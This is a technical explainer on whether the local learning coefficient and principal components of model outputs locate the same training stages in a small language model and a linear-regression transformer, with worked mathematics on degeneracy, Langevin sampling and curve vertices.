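# Do principal components of model outputs and the local learning coefficient find the same training stages?

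## The two transformers and the question of training stages

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training changes the weights in small steps to reduce the loss, a measure of the network's error on some data. Researchers usually record the network's development by saving copies of the weights, called checkpoints, at intervals. The network changes very little from one checkpoint to the next, but over thousands of steps the kind of change can differ a good deal. Early in training, a language model may learn little more than which word fragments tend to follow which. Much later, most of its gains may come from using text several hundred words back. A stage is a stretch of training with one characteristic kind of change, and a stage boundary is the step where the next stage begins.

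The loss curve often fails to show training stages because it averages over a very large number of predictions, so an ability that affects only some of them can form while the curve falls smoothly. A researcher who already suspects what the network is learning can do better by testing for that ability at every checkpoint. Nanda and colleagues built such measures for transformers doing modular arithmetic, as part of reverse-engineering how those networks worked. But these tests require knowing what to test for, and nobody has a list of what a large model is about to learn. A detector that needs only the checkpoints and some data is therefore appealing. It would find the steps at which the network starts changing in a different way, though someone would still have to find out what changed there. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) argues that such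 shifts matter for safety because abilities sometimes form abruptly during training, and undesired or dangerous behaviour could do the same.

Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *The Developmental Landscape of In-Context Learning*, proposed two methods for detecting training stages and applied both to the same training runs. The first version of the paper, from February 2024, is the main comparison of the two. One method tracks the estimated local learning coefficient (LLC), which measures how degenerate the loss is around the current weights, or roughly how much room there is to shift the weights without changing the loss. It marks steps where the LLC curve goes flat. The other, essential dynamics, tracks the network's outputs on fixed inputs and marks turning points in the path they trace across checkpoints. The paper used the LLC to find the stage boundaries and essential dynamics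 to corroborate them. A retitled later version, *Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers* (2024), relied on the LLC alone.

The term "stage" comes from developmental biology, where cells of one type pass through the same recognisable phases although no two cells are exactly alike. A stage in this sense need not be sudden, so Hoogland and colleagues avoid the physicist's term "phase transition". Some of the stages they report last more than a hundred thousand steps.

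### In-context learning, bigrams and induction heads

Both networks are transformers, the architecture behind current language models. A transformer takes a sequence of tokens (for text, words or fragments of words) and makes a prediction at each position from its context, the tokens up to that point. Attention heads move information between positions. At each position, a head divides a fixed amount of attention among the current and earlier positions and brings in information from each in proportion to the attention it receives.

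In-context learning is the ability to do better at a new task by using the context, with no change to the weights. Some researchers measure it by putting a few worked examples of a task into the prompt. Olsson and colleagues preferred a broader definition, in which in-context learning is present when the loss falls at later positions in the context. Their score is the loss at the 500th token minus the loss at the 50th, averaged over many texts, so a more negative score means more in-context learning. They picked the two positions somewhat arbitrarily and found that other choices left their conclusions unchanged. Hoogland and colleagues used the same score for their language model, averaged over 100,000 validation texts.

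Much of what a language model learns first requires only a short context. A bigram is a pair of consecutive tokens. Counting the bigrams in the training text gives the frequencies of the tokens that follow each token, and a model given only the current token can do no better than predict those frequencies. When tokens are word fragments, much of this learning is spelling. For example, "le" comes after "strugg", and "out" often comes after "ab". To track this learning, Hoogland and colleagues computed a bigram score, the cross-entropy between the model's predictions and the counted frequencies at 5,000 positions. Cross-entropy measures the mismatch between two probability distributions, and here it is lowest when the model's predictions match the counted frequencies exactly.

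An induction head does something a table of bigrams cannot. Suppose a text contains the token A followed by B, and A turns up again later. The head raises the probability that B comes next, whatever A and B happen to be. After "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", it favours "sat on the mat". The mechanism, as Olsson and colleagues describe it, takes two heads in different layers:

1. A head in the earlier layer, a previous-token head, copies into each position information about the token just before it.
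2. A head in the later layer, the induction head proper, can then pick out the position whose preceding token matches the current one. It attends to that position and makes the token there more likely as the next prediction.

A transformer with a single attention layer therefore has no induction heads of this type. *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* (2024) describes the simplest induction pattern as an "in-context bigram". Unlike an ordinary bigram, which is a regularity of the whole training corpus, an in-context bigram may hold in only one document. The weights store the frequencies of ordinary bigrams, but for in-context bigrams they contain only the rule for reading them from the context.

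Each half of the mechanism has its own test. For the previous-token heads, Hoogland and colleagues ran the model on 10,000 random sequences and recorded how much attention each head paid to the preceding token. For the induction heads, they used another 10,000 random sequences in which A occurs twice and B follows the first A. The prefix-matching score is the attention from the second A back to B. (The paper's appendix gives the target as the first A instead, which does not fit the definition in Olsson and colleagues.) Both tests rely on prior knowledge of the mechanism, and they provide an outside check on the two detectors.

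### The two models

The language model has the same architecture as the models studied in earlier work on induction heads, so that the results would be comparable. Its two layers contain only attention heads, whereas most transformers also have a small feed-forward network, or MLP, in each layer. The regression transformer has MLPs, and it is useful because the best possible solution to its problem is known from statistics.

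| | Language model | Regression transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Layers | 2, attention only | 2, attention and MLP |
| Attention heads per layer | 8 | 4 |
| Width of internal vectors | 256 | 64 |
| Parameters | 3,355,016 | 51,717 |
| Data | subset of the Pile | synthetic linear regression |
| Context | 1,024 tokens | up to 8 pairs (x, y) |
| Training steps | 50,000 | 500,000 |
| Sequences per step | 100 | 256 |
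| Learning rate | 0.001, constant | rises to 0.003, then falls |
| Weight decay | 0.05 | none |
| Runs in the February version | 1 | 5 |

The Pile is a large public collection of varied text. The model trained for 50,000 steps on 100 sequences each, a total of 5 million sequences or about 5 billion tokens, and saw each sequence once. (The February version lists 10 million training samples, but Hoogland and colleagues give 5 million in the later version, which matches this calculation.) About three quarters of the parameters only convert tokens into internal vectors and back, and about 524,000 are attention weights.

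That share would have been even larger with an ordinary vocabulary. The tokenizer of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, has about 50,000 tokens, and the team cut it to 5,000 to keep the model small. Hoogland and colleagues suspect that the smaller vocabulary also made the end of bigram learning stand out more clearly, because each bigram comes up more often when there are fewer distinct tokens.

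The regression transformer is trained on linear regression problems rather than text. A task is a vector t of four numbers, drawn at random from a standard normal distribution. Each input x is another such vector, and the output y is the dot product t·x plus normal noise with variance 0.125. For example, if t is (2, −1, 0, 1) and x is (1, 1, 0, 2), then y is 3 plus noise with a standard deviation of about 0.35. Each context uses a single task and lists eight inputs, each followed by its output except the last. The network is not given t and has to predict each y from its x and the pairs before it, so it has no examples for the first prediction and seven for the eighth. The loss is the squared error averaged over all eight predictions.

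In-context learning here means inferring t from the examples, because every context has a new t that the weights cannot store. The counterpart of bigram prediction is the best guess without any context, which is zero for every x because tasks average to zero. Its expected squared error is 4.125, of which 4 comes from not knowing the task and 0.125 from noise. Four pairs without noise would normally be enough to determine the four unknown numbers, so Hoogland and colleagues split the in-context learning score in two. The improvement from the first prediction to the fourth reflects how well the network locates the task, and the improvement from the fourth to the eighth reflects how well it refines the estimate against noise.

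The learning rate schedule and the choice of checkpoints both affect any comparison of stage boundaries in the regression runs. The learning rate rises for the first half of training and falls for the second, so early and late steps differ partly because of the training procedure. The two detectors also used different checkpoints. Essential dynamics used 5,000, one every 100 steps. LLC estimation takes a lot of compute, so the team saved 190 checkpoints for it, 100 at even intervals over the run and 90 at logarithmic intervals, which are concentrated in the early steps. Late in training, neighbouring LLC estimates can therefore be up to about 5,000 steps apart, and an LLC boundary there cannot be located much more precisely than that. For the language model, the team saved a checkpoint every 10 steps and based most of the analysis on every tenth one.

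### Principal component analysis

Essential dynamics is based on principal component analysis (PCA), a standard way to describe points in many dimensions by a few directions. The first principal component is the direction along which the points spread out most. The second is the direction at right angles to the first that accounts for the most remaining spread, and so on. The components are the eigenvectors of the data's covariance matrix. Each component's share of the total variance is its eigenvalue divided by the sum of all the eigenvalues. A checkpoint's coordinate along a component is its PC score.

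A made-up case with two outputs and four checkpoints shows the arithmetic.

| Checkpoint | Output 1 | Output 2 | PC1 score | PC2 score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | −4.24 | −1.41 |
| 2 | 4 | 0 | −1.41 | 1.41 |
| 3 | 6 | 2 | 1.41 | 1.41 |
| 4 | 6 | 6 | 4.24 | −1.41 |

The outputs average 4 and 2. After subtracting these means, the sum of squares is 24 for each output and the sum of their products is 16. The matrix with 24 on the diagonal and 16 off the diagonal has eigenvectors (1, 1)/√2 and (1, −1)/√2, with eigenvalues 40 and 8. The first component is joint growth of the two outputs and explains 40/48, or 83%, of the variance. The second is the lead of output 1 over output 2 and explains the other 17%.

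The PC1 score climbs steadily. The PC2 score rises, levels off and falls back, because output 1 grew mostly early and output 2 mostly late. Plotted against each other, the two scores form an arch that peaks where growth shifts from output 1 to output 2. Essential dynamics is used to find turning points like this one, but across thousands of outputs instead of two. A turning point alone proves little, since random walks also produce arches.

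Olsson and colleagues were the first to study the development of transformers in this way. They recorded the loss on the same 10,000 tokens at dozens of checkpoints for several models and projected these losses into a shared plane. Hoogland and colleagues used the models' outputs instead of their losses, took many more checkpoints, and added a geometric criterion for when a turn in the trajectory counts.

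### The question

Do the two signals put the stage boundaries at the same training steps? If so, do they count as independent evidence for each boundary?

The first of these needs a standard for "the same", because both signals involve smoothing and neither can place a boundary at an exact step. One can measure the gap between a turning point in the outputs and the nearest LLC boundary. It matters whether this gap is measured in steps or as a ratio of steps, because a gap of 1,500 steps is large if the stage before it lasted 1,000 steps but negligible if that stage lasted 100,000.

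The second is harder. Two measurements support each other more strongly when they are less likely to be wrong together. Here both come from the same training run, and the LLC is estimated from a loss that is computed from the network's outputs. But an LLC estimate uses the loss at many nearby weight settings that training never visited, and the outputs at a checkpoint contain no information about those. The order of the work also matters, because Hoogland and colleagues first drew the boundaries from the LLC and then treated a turning point near the end of a stage as "further evidence for the correctness of the boundary". The strength of that evidence depends on how easily such a turning point could have appeared there anyway.

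## Stage boundaries from the local learning coefficient

Hoogland and colleagues used the LLC to set their stage boundaries, so any uncertainty in the LLC affects every comparison with essential dynamics. The LLC comes from singular learning theory, a branch of Bayesian statistics that Sumio Watanabe developed for models, such as neural networks, in which many weight settings compute the same function.

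### Degeneracy as a volume exponent

Take weights w∗ at a local minimum of the loss and draw a small ball around them. Let V(ε) be the volume of the part of the ball where the loss is within ε of its minimum. This volume shrinks as ε shrinks, and Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, define the LLC by how fast it does so. For small ε,

V(ε) ≈ c · ε^λ · (log 1/ε)^(m−1)

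where c is a constant, λ is the LLC and m is a whole number called the multiplicity. When m is 1, halving ε multiplies the volume by 2^(−λ), so it takes λ more bits to specify the weights to the tighter tolerance. This is why the LLC also serves as a measure of complexity. A low LLC means that plenty of room remains around w∗ even at a very strict tolerance.

With only two weights, the areas can be worked out by hand.

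| Loss | Area with loss at most ε | LLC | Area shrinks by, when ε goes from 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻⁸ |
|---|---|---|---|
| w₁² + w₂² | πε | 1 | 10,000 times |
| w₁⁴ + w₂⁴ | about 3.7 · ε^(1/2) | 1/2 | 100 times |
| w₁²w₂⁴ | 8 · ε^(1/4) − 4 · ε^(1/2) | 1/4 | about 10 times |

For w₁² + w₂² the region is a disc of radius √ε. For w₁⁴ + w₂⁴ it is a rounded square whose sides scale as ε^(1/4), so its area scales as ε^(1/2). The loss w₁²w₂⁴ is zero along both axes, and the table gives the area for weights between −1 and 1. When |w₂| < ε^(1/4), the loss is below ε for every w₁ in that range. This strip determines the exponent because the strip along the other axis is much thinner.

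*Exact Algebraic Computation of Learning Coefficients for Two-Dimensional Singular Models* (Sergeant-Perthuis, Tsigaridas and Tsukahara, 2026) gives an exact algorithm for two-weight polynomial losses, based on a graphical rule that confirms these values. Each term of the polynomial is a point whose coordinates are its two exponents. The rule uses the convex hull of these points and everything above and to the right of each one. If the diagonal enters this region at (δ, δ), the LLC is 1/δ. The diagonal enters at (1, 1) for w₁² + w₂², at (2, 2) for w₁⁴ + w₂⁴ and at (4, 4) for w₁²w₂⁴. The rule works only in suitable coordinates, so the algorithm has to find a change of variables that produces them. For example, the rule would give 1 for (w₁ − w₂)² in the original coordinates, but the low-loss region is a strip of width proportional to √ε, so the LLC is 1/2.

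*Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, the latest version of the paper by Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024), points out that the LLC does not measure curvature. The loss 100w₁² + w₂² has a much steeper valley than w₁² + w₂², but both have an LLC of 1 because the factor of 100 changes c and not the exponent. At an ordinary quadratic minimum with d weights, the LLC is d/2. Each weight that has no effect on the loss lowers the LLC by 1/2, and each weight with a quartic effect lowers it by 1/4. For the regression transformer, d/2 is about 25,900.

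The size of the ball is a free choice. *Almost Bayesian*, a 2025 paper on stochastic gradient descent, notes that enlarging the ball can lower the LLC but never raise it, because the most degenerate point inside it determines the exponent.

### Why plateaus might separate stages

Bayesian inference keeps a probability distribution over weight settings, the posterior, and updates it as data come in. The local free energy F of a neighbourhood is −log ∫ exp(−nℓ(w)) φ(w) dw, where n is the number of samples, ℓ is the average loss on them, φ is the prior and the integral runs over the neighbourhood. Lower free energy means more posterior probability. For large n, Watanabe's free energy formula gives

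F ≈ n · ℓ(w∗) + λ · log n − (m − 1) · log log n

up to a term that stays bounded. The first two terms trade accuracy against degeneracy, and accuracy counts for more as n grows. Suppose that one minimum has a loss 0.01 lower than another but an LLC 10 higher. At 1,000 samples its lower loss is worth 10 units of free energy and its higher LLC costs 69, so the posterior favours the simpler minimum. At 100,000 samples the lower loss is worth 1,000 and the LLC costs only 115. The balance tips at about 9,100 samples, and the posterior then moves abruptly, because probability depends exponentially on free energy.

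Between such moves the posterior stays at one minimum with one LLC, so a plot of the LLC against n would look like a staircase. Hoogland and colleagues apply this picture to training only by analogy, because stochastic gradient descent holds a single weight setting instead of a distribution, and a training step is not a sample size. The main evidence for the analogy comes from Chen, Lau and colleagues (2023), in *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition*. They studied small autoencoders, which are networks that compress their input and reconstruct it, and found rapid transitions in both Bayesian inference and ordinary training, with sudden changes in the estimated LLC. Hoogland and colleagues expect the changes in larger networks to be more gradual, separated by brief pauses that mark the stage boundaries.

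The staircase in this example only goes up, but the estimated LLC of both transformers also falls during parts of training. In the February version, stages are type A if the LLC rises and type B if it falls. A falling LLC lowers the free energy if the loss stays the same, so type B stages do not contradict the formula. However, no theory yet explains when they should occur. Hoogland and colleagues described their justification as empirical, based on other measurements that show recognisable changes within the stages. Their working hypothesis was that at a boundary, parts of the model are at critical points for parts of the data.

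### Estimating the LLC by sampling

The volume law leads to a way of estimating λ without measuring any volumes. Suppose a sampler draws weights near w∗ with probability proportional to exp(−nβℓ(w)), where β is a positive number called the inverse temperature. Weights with high loss are individually unlikely, but there are more of them. If the volume grows as ε^λ, the excess loss of the draws follows a gamma distribution with mean λ/(nβ). Multiplying the average excess by nβ therefore recovers λ:

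estimated LLC = nβ · (E[ℓ(w)] − ℓ(w∗))

For the loss w₁² + w₂², each weight is normally distributed with variance 1/(2nβ), so the average loss is 1/(nβ) and the estimate is 1, which is correct. Lau and colleagues derived the same formula by solving the free energy formula for λ. F is too hard to compute, so they replaced it with the average of nℓ at β = 1/log n, which Watanabe had shown agrees with F to leading order.

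In a network with millions of weights, the sampler also needs something to keep it near the checkpoint. Lau and colleagues add a penalty on distance, which makes the sampling probability proportional to exp(−nβℓ(w) − (γ/2)‖w − w∗‖²). The number γ is the localisation strength. The sampler itself is stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics, which resembles ordinary training with added noise:

1. Start at the checkpoint, with w = w∗.
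2. Draw a batch of data and compute the loss and its gradient at w.
3. Change w by −(η/2) · (nβ · gradient + γ(w − w∗)), where η is the step size, and add normal noise with variance η to every weight. The gradient pulls the weights towards lower loss, the localisation term pulls them back to the checkpoint, and the noise spreads them out.
4. Record the batch loss and return to step 2.
5. After the last step, average the recorded losses, subtract the checkpoint's loss and multiply by nβ. Average the result over several independent chains.

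(Hoogland and colleagues print the update with the opposite signs, which would send the weights uphill and away from the checkpoint. This is presumably a misprint, as Lau and colleagues give the signs above.)

For the language model, Hoogland and colleagues ran 20 chains of 200 steps at each checkpoint, with batches of 100 sequences, which took about 200 GPU hours. For the regression transformer, they ran 10 chains of 5,000 steps and discarded the first 1,000 steps of each. They reused the same random noise at every checkpoint, so neighbouring estimates share much of their sampling error. This makes the curve smoother, although the difference is barely noticeable except late in training.

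They also sampled at a higher temperature than the theory prescribes, setting nβ to m/log m, where m is now the batch size. With the prescribed value, a larger dataset requires a smaller step size, and the gradient term eventually dominates the noise. For the language model, nβ is about 21.7.

The localisation penalty also affects the estimate. A direction in which the loss is aw² should contribute 1/2 to the LLC whatever the value of a. With the penalty, it contributes 1/2 divided by 1 + γ/(2anβ). At the language model's settings, with γ at 100, a direction with a = 2.3 contributes half of what it should, and flatter directions contribute less. (The paper's table of settings lists γ as 200 instead of 100, which would strengthen the effect.) The estimated LLC therefore depends somewhat on curvature, although the LLC itself does not.

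Hoogland and colleagues checked whether they could find the same stages from curvature alone. In the regression transformer, they tracked the trace and largest eigenvalues of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, and found only one of the four boundaries. From about step 20,000 the curvature fell while the LLC was still rising, so the LLC does not simply track the sharpest curvature. The check is less informative about directions of moderate curvature, because a few very sharp ones dominate the Hessian statistics.

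### From a curve to boundaries

The estimates at successive checkpoints form a noisy curve. Hoogland and colleagues fit a Gaussian process to it, a standard smoothing method that gives some control over how smooth the result is. They then compute the slope of the fitted curve against the logarithm of the training step and place a boundary wherever the slope is zero.

The slope of a smooth curve changes sign between a rising stage and a falling stage, so it must be zero somewhere between them. The slope need not reach zero between two rising stages, because the curve may only slow down and speed up again. If the slope did go below zero, there would be a short falling stage with a boundary at each end. To handle two rising stages in a row, Hoogland and colleagues count a step as a boundary if the absolute slope is below a chosen threshold and at a local minimum. Without the second condition,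 several neighbouring checkpoints could count as boundaries.

Half of the published boundaries depend on this tolerance because the LLC curve pauses there without changing direction. The language model's five stages, LM1 to LM5, are of types A, A, B, A and A. Its LLC curve changes direction at the ends of LM2 and LM3, and pauses in its rise at the ends of LM1 and LM4. The regression transformer's stages, LR1 to LR5, are of types A, A, B, B and A. Its LLC curve changes direction at the ends of LR2 and LR4, pauses in its rise at the end of LR1, and pauses in its fall at the end of LR3. A looser tolerance could add more boundaries. The February version reports near-plateaus in the regression transformer that, together with other measurements, suggest further divisions within LR2, LR3 and LR4.

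The choice between steps and log steps matters only for the pauses. The slope against log t is t times the slope against t, by the chain rule. Since t is positive, both slopes are zero at the same steps on any given smoothed curve, though changing the smoothing can still move a peak, especially a lopsided one. A pause, or near-plateau, is a minimum of the absolute slope, and multiplying by t moves that minimum. Suppose the LLC rises at a rate of 1 + 4(t/10,000 − 1)² units per 10,000 steps. The rise is slowest at step 10,000 when measured against steps, but at about step 8,330 when measured against log steps. If the slowest rate were 1.4 instead of 1, the slope against log steps would have no dip, and the near-plateau would vanish.

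This shift is always towards earlier steps, because the factor t grows during training. In the example, the shift is about 1,700 steps, which could be mistaken for a disagreement with another detector even though it comes only from the choice of axis. Using log steps also makes a fixed tolerance stricter later in training. The curve must be 100 times flatter per step at step 100,000 than at step 1,000 to pass the same threshold. Hoogland and colleagues chose log steps because the LLC, like the loss, changes more slowly as training goes on.

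They list four choices that affect the boundaries: the spacing of the checkpoints, the amount of smoothing, whether to use steps or log steps, and the tolerance. Once people have made these choices, a program can find the boundaries without further human judgment, but a different tolerance could give a different number of stages from the same estimates.

### Estimates at checkpoints that are not minima

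The LLC is defined at a local minimum, but a checkpoint in the middle of training usually is not one. The loss still slopes downward in some directions, and the sampler can drift along them to lower losses. For example, if the loss is linear with gradient g, the estimate is −(nβ)²g²/γ when it should be zero. With the language model's settings, including γ = 100, this is about −4.7g².

Stronger localisation reduces this error but also suppresses the contributions of flatter directions. A growing gradient could lower the estimated LLC even if degeneracy doesn't change. The estimate drops by just 1.57 in the language model's only type B stage, so such an error could matter there, although nobody has shown that it does.

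Hoogland and colleagues acknowledge that theory does not justify these estimates, but defend them on empirical grounds. Lau and colleagues had recovered known values at weights found by ordinary training, which may not be exact minima. Chen and colleagues had obtained sensible results away from minima. In the two transformers, the estimates were stable throughout training once localisation was strong enough. Hoogland and colleagues suggest that the procedure may be measuring the LLC of a different function that has a critical point at the current weights, but they leave open which function that is.

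The losses also depart from the theory because it assumes independent samples, while a transformer's predictions at different positions of one context share most of their input. For the regression transformer, the team compared estimates from this loss with estimates from a proper likelihood. The selected checkpoints ranked in the same order under both, and the values were nearly the same except at the final checkpoint.

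### Sampler settings and noise

If the sampler's gradient term is too large, the estimates explode. If the step size is too small, the chain does not have time to converge, and if localisation is too weak, the chain escapes to a better solution elsewhere. Chen and colleagues saw such escapes at critical points with high loss when the step size was badly chosen. Smaller steps helped but required longer chains, and the team chose step sizes by hand so that most chains passed a diagnostic test.

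Settings that work for one network may not work for another, or for the same network at another point in training. *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions* (2025) lists settings for five experiments, with step sizes from 0.00001 to 0.003. Hoogland and colleagues tuned the regression settings on final checkpoints, then checked some earlier ones, because settings that work at the end of training can cause divergence earlier. Each boundary curve uses one group of settings throughout, so differences along it do not come from retuning, but the estimates can still be more accurate at some checkpoints than at others.

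Noise is the biggest problem late in training. The language model's LM5 could be divided further, but Hoogland and colleagues draw no conclusion from this because the late estimates are too noisy. In the regression transformer, repeated estimates with different random seeds have a standard deviation of 4.2, averaged over training, which is larger than the rise of 3.56 in LR5. The fitted curve pools many checkpoints, so it can show a trend smaller than the noise in one estimate, but the evidence for this final rise is much weaker than for the rise of 149 in LR2.

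The learning rate may also have influenced the late regression stages. When Lau and colleagues trained ResNet18, an image classifier, higher learning rates led to lower estimated LLCs. The regression transformer's LLC falls for much of the time that the learning rate is rising to its peak at step 250,000, and starts to rise at about step 320,000, while the learning rate is falling. The schedule may therefore have helped produce that last boundary. Runs at a constant learning rate would test this.

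### Tests against known values

Checking an LLC estimator requires networks whose exact LLC is known, but for most networks nobody can calculate it. The algorithm of Sergeant-Perthuis and colleagues gives exact values but handles only two weights. Deep linear networks, which multiply their input by a series of matrices, allow tests on larger models. A single matrix could compute the same function, but deep linear networks have highly degenerate minima whose LLCs mathematicians have recently worked out.

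*From Global to Local* (Hitchcock and Hoogland, 2025) used these networks to test five samplers, including the plain Langevin sampler behind the transformer results. The tests used weights with exactly known LLCs, at the most degenerate minima in networks of up to about 100 million parameters and at more typical minima in smaller networks. Every sampler's estimates were correct on average at some step size. But with plain Langevin sampling, a significant fraction of the estimates diverged at the step sizes where the average error was close to zero. A variant with RMSProp preconditioning, which rescales each weight's step by the recent size of its gradients, was accurate over a wider range of step sizes.

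The order of the estimates matters more than their absolute values for locating boundaries. If a sampler always ranks checkpoints correctly, the peaks and troughs of the LLC curve stay in place even when every value is wrong. Hitchcock and Hoogland therefore counted how often pairs of estimates were in the right order, and the RMSProp variant again did well over a wider range of step sizes. Plain Langevin sampling gave accurate estimates at typical minima but consistently low ones at the most degenerate minima. An error that varies with degeneracy can leave the curve's peaks in place but changes its slopes, which makes boundaries that depend on a tolerance less reliable.

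The same team also estimated LLCs over training for individual attention heads in a four-layer, attention-only transformer trained on the Pile. The RMSProp variant gave consistent curves, but plain Langevin sampling did not. When the step size was too large, plain sampling could also return plausible but inaccurate estimates with no obvious warning sign. This network is close in design to the language model that Hoogland and colleagues studied, so the result is a reason for caution about their LLC curve. It does not show that the curve is wrong, because they estimated the LLC of the whole network and tuned their own settings.

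These tests don't resolve the mid-training problem, because the deep linear networks were all at exact minima. No theorem resolves it either, since existing proofs that Langevin sampling converges generally assume that the gradient grows at most linearly with distance. Hitchcock and Hoogland show that this assumption fails for deep linear networks with two or more layers, whose loss is a polynomial of degree four or higher. They describe the sampler's success in practice as an open theoretical problem.

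### The boundaries in other training runs

The language model's stages in the February version came from a single run and could have been an accident of it. For the latest version, Hoogland and colleagues estimated LLC curves for five seeds in each setting, varying the initial weights and the order of the training batches. All five language models showed LM1 to LM4. In three of the five, the rule split LM5 further, which fits the warning about late noise. All five regression transformers showed LR1 to LR5. The paper reports "remarkably little variance" among them but doesn't quantify the spread of the boundary steps.

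Some boundaries that depend on the tolerance, such as the ends of LM1 and LR1, are reproducible across runs, so the pauses there are unlikely to be chance fluctuations in a single curve. The drop in LM3 is small but appears in every language model, so random sampling error is a poor explanation for it. But the runs in each setting share an architecture, training procedure and estimation method, so a systematic error could appear at the same point in all five. The gradient at checkpoints that are not minima could cause such an error.

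## Stage boundaries from principal components of outputs

Essential dynamics needs no sampling of nearby weights. It uses only what the network computes on some fixed inputs. The name comes from molecular dynamics, where researchers apply PCA to the motion of proteins. Hoogland and colleagues apply it to training in six steps:

1. Choose a set of inputs and keep it fixed.
2. Run every checkpoint on these inputs and write its outputs as one long vector.
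3. Stack the vectors into a matrix and extract the first three principal components.
4. Smooth each PC score over time with a Gaussian kernel, and plot the scores against each other in pairs. This gives three plane curves: PC1 against PC2, PC1 against PC3, and PC2 against PC3.
5. At each point of each curve, draw the circle that fits the curve best there.
6. Look for steps where the centres of these circles trace a cusp, or sharp point, and check whether this happens at the same step in all three plots.

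A person does the last step by looking at the plots, but a program can find the LLC boundaries once its settings are fixed.

### What the output vectors contain

For the language model, each vector has 10,000 entries, one logit for each of 10,000 random tokens, each from a different text and position. A logit is the score the network gives a candidate next token before the softmax function turns the scores of all 5,000 candidates into probabilities. Adding the same number to all 5,000 scores leaves the probabilities unchanged, so a single logit, unlike a log-probability, can drift while the model's predictions stay the same.

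The team ran 1,024 sequences through the regression transformer and kept all of its outputs. Each sequence has 16 tokens, an x and a y for each of the eight pairs, and the network outputs five numbers at each token. That makes 80 numbers per sequence and 81,920 in total. The loss uses only 8 of the 80, the predictions of y at the eight x tokens.

The other 72 numbers carry a different kind of information. The network's last layer has a separate row of weights for each of its five outputs, and the loss depends on only one row. The other four receive no gradient and, without weight decay, keep their random initial values throughout training, so 64 of the 80 numbers are readouts of the network's final internal vectors through fixed random weights. During LR3 and LR4, many of the weights that rescale these vectors shrink to zero, which should change these readouts even if the predictions hardly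 change. Hoogland and colleagues' method therefore partly tracks internal structure in the regression transformer, although they call it "behavioral".

### Components and smoothing

The first three components explain 78% of the variance in both models. The checkpoints are evenly spaced and equally weighted, so longer stages have more influence on the components. LR1 lasts 1,000 of the regression transformer's 500,000 steps and supplies about 10 of its 5,000 checkpoints, so the components mostly describe later training.

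The PC scores must be smoothed because differentiation amplifies noise. The fitted circles depend on second derivatives of the scores, and a cusp in the path of the circles' centres depends on third derivatives. The smoothing kernel's standard deviation grows from 50 to 160 over the language model's first 30,000 steps. In the regression transformer it grows from 15 in LR1 to 60 halfway through LR2. The paper doesn't give the unit. It can hardly be training steps, because the regression checkpoints are 100 steps apart and a kernel 15 steps wide would do nothing. If the unit is checkpoints, the kernel in LR1 has a standard deviation of 1,500 steps, which is longer than LR1 itself. It would then be hard to locate a turn that early in training to within a thousand steps.

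### Vertices

The best-fitting circle at a point of a plane curve is the osculating circle. It passes through the point in the same direction as the curve and bends at the same rate. For a curve (x(t), y(t)), its radius is

(x′² + y′²)^(3/2) / |x′y″ − y′x″|

where the primes are derivatives with respect to t. At most points the curve soon leaves its circle. At a vertex it stays close for longer, as if it were orbiting the centre. To be exact, the first three derivatives of the squared distance to the centre are all zero at a vertex, whereas at an ordinary point only the first two are.

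Hoogland and colleagues illustrate this with the parabola (t, 1 − t²), which has a vertex at its top, where t = 0. The osculating circle there has radius 1/2 and centre (0, 1/2). (The paper gives this centre correctly at first, but later prints it as (0, 1).) The squared distance from the parabola to the centre is

t² + (1/2 − t²)² = t² + 1/4 − t² + t⁴ = 1/4 + t⁴

The quadratic terms cancel, so the distance barely changes near the vertex. At t = 0.3 it is 0.508, 1.6% more than at the vertex. A quadratic term remains for any other centre on the axis. For example, the squared distance from (0, 0) is 1 − t² + t⁴.

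The centres of a curve's osculating circles trace out a second curve, the evolute. For this parabola, the evolute is (−4t³, 1/2 − 3t²). The derivatives of both coordinates are zero at t = 0, where the evolute turns back and forms a cusp that points at the vertex. We can therefore find vertices by looking for cusps in the evolute. Vertices also show up as dark rings in a plot of the circles, because many neighbouring points have nearly the same circle.

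A vertex depends on the shape of the curve, not on how fast a point moves along it, so choosing between steps and log steps can't move a vertex on a given curve, though it does move some LLC boundaries. Checkpoint spacing can move a vertex because it affects both the principal components and the smoothing.

### Forms and influence ranges

A vertex in a single plot could be an accident of the projection, so Hoogland and colleagues don't interpret it on its own. They look for a form, which is a training step together with a point Q in the space of the three leading components. At that step, each of the three plane curves must have either a vertex whose circle is centred on Q or a cusp at Q, where Q is projected onto the same plane as the curve. Since Q is a point in output space, it can be converted back into outputs, such as 10,000 logits, and examined. The network may never produce these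 outputs, because its trajectory can go around Q without reaching it.

Each form also has an influence range, the interval of steps over which the output trajectory stays at a nearly constant distance from Q. This range appears as a flat bottom in a plot of the squared distance against training time. The team marked the start and end of each range on these plots without stating a numerical tolerance.

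Forms are meant to replace a simpler way of finding stage boundaries, which is to look for points where development almost stops. This could work in some systems that follow a gradient, including certain linear networks, because they move from one critical point of the loss to the next and almost stop at each. But the language model's loss curve has no clear plateaus, and Hoogland and colleagues saw no stops in its output trajectory. They hypothesize that at a stage boundary, the network has finished learning one thing while it is still learning others.

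A toy model makes this precise. Suppose that for some set J of inputs there is a heuristic, a suboptimal solution that the network can reach quickly. In a language model, the heuristic might be to predict from bigram frequencies where using a longer context would do better. Under squared error, the gradient of the loss is then approximately the gradient of E + S. E is the squared distance between the outputs and the heuristic on J, and S is the squared distance between the outputs and the correct answers on all other inputs. The toy model assumes that E falls fast and S falls slowly. At some step t₀, the outputs on J are as close to the heuristic as they get, so E is at its minimum, but the loss keeps falling because S does.

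This explains how training could pass a milestone without a plateau in the loss, but not why the milestone should be a vertex, which requires the first three derivatives of E to be zero at t₀. Hoogland and colleagues add this as an assumption. It is a strong one, because an ordinary minimum is quadratic, with a nonzero second derivative. For example, if an output passes the heuristic's value of 0.6 at a steady speed on its way to the correct value of 1, its squared distance from the heuristic has a quadratic minimum.

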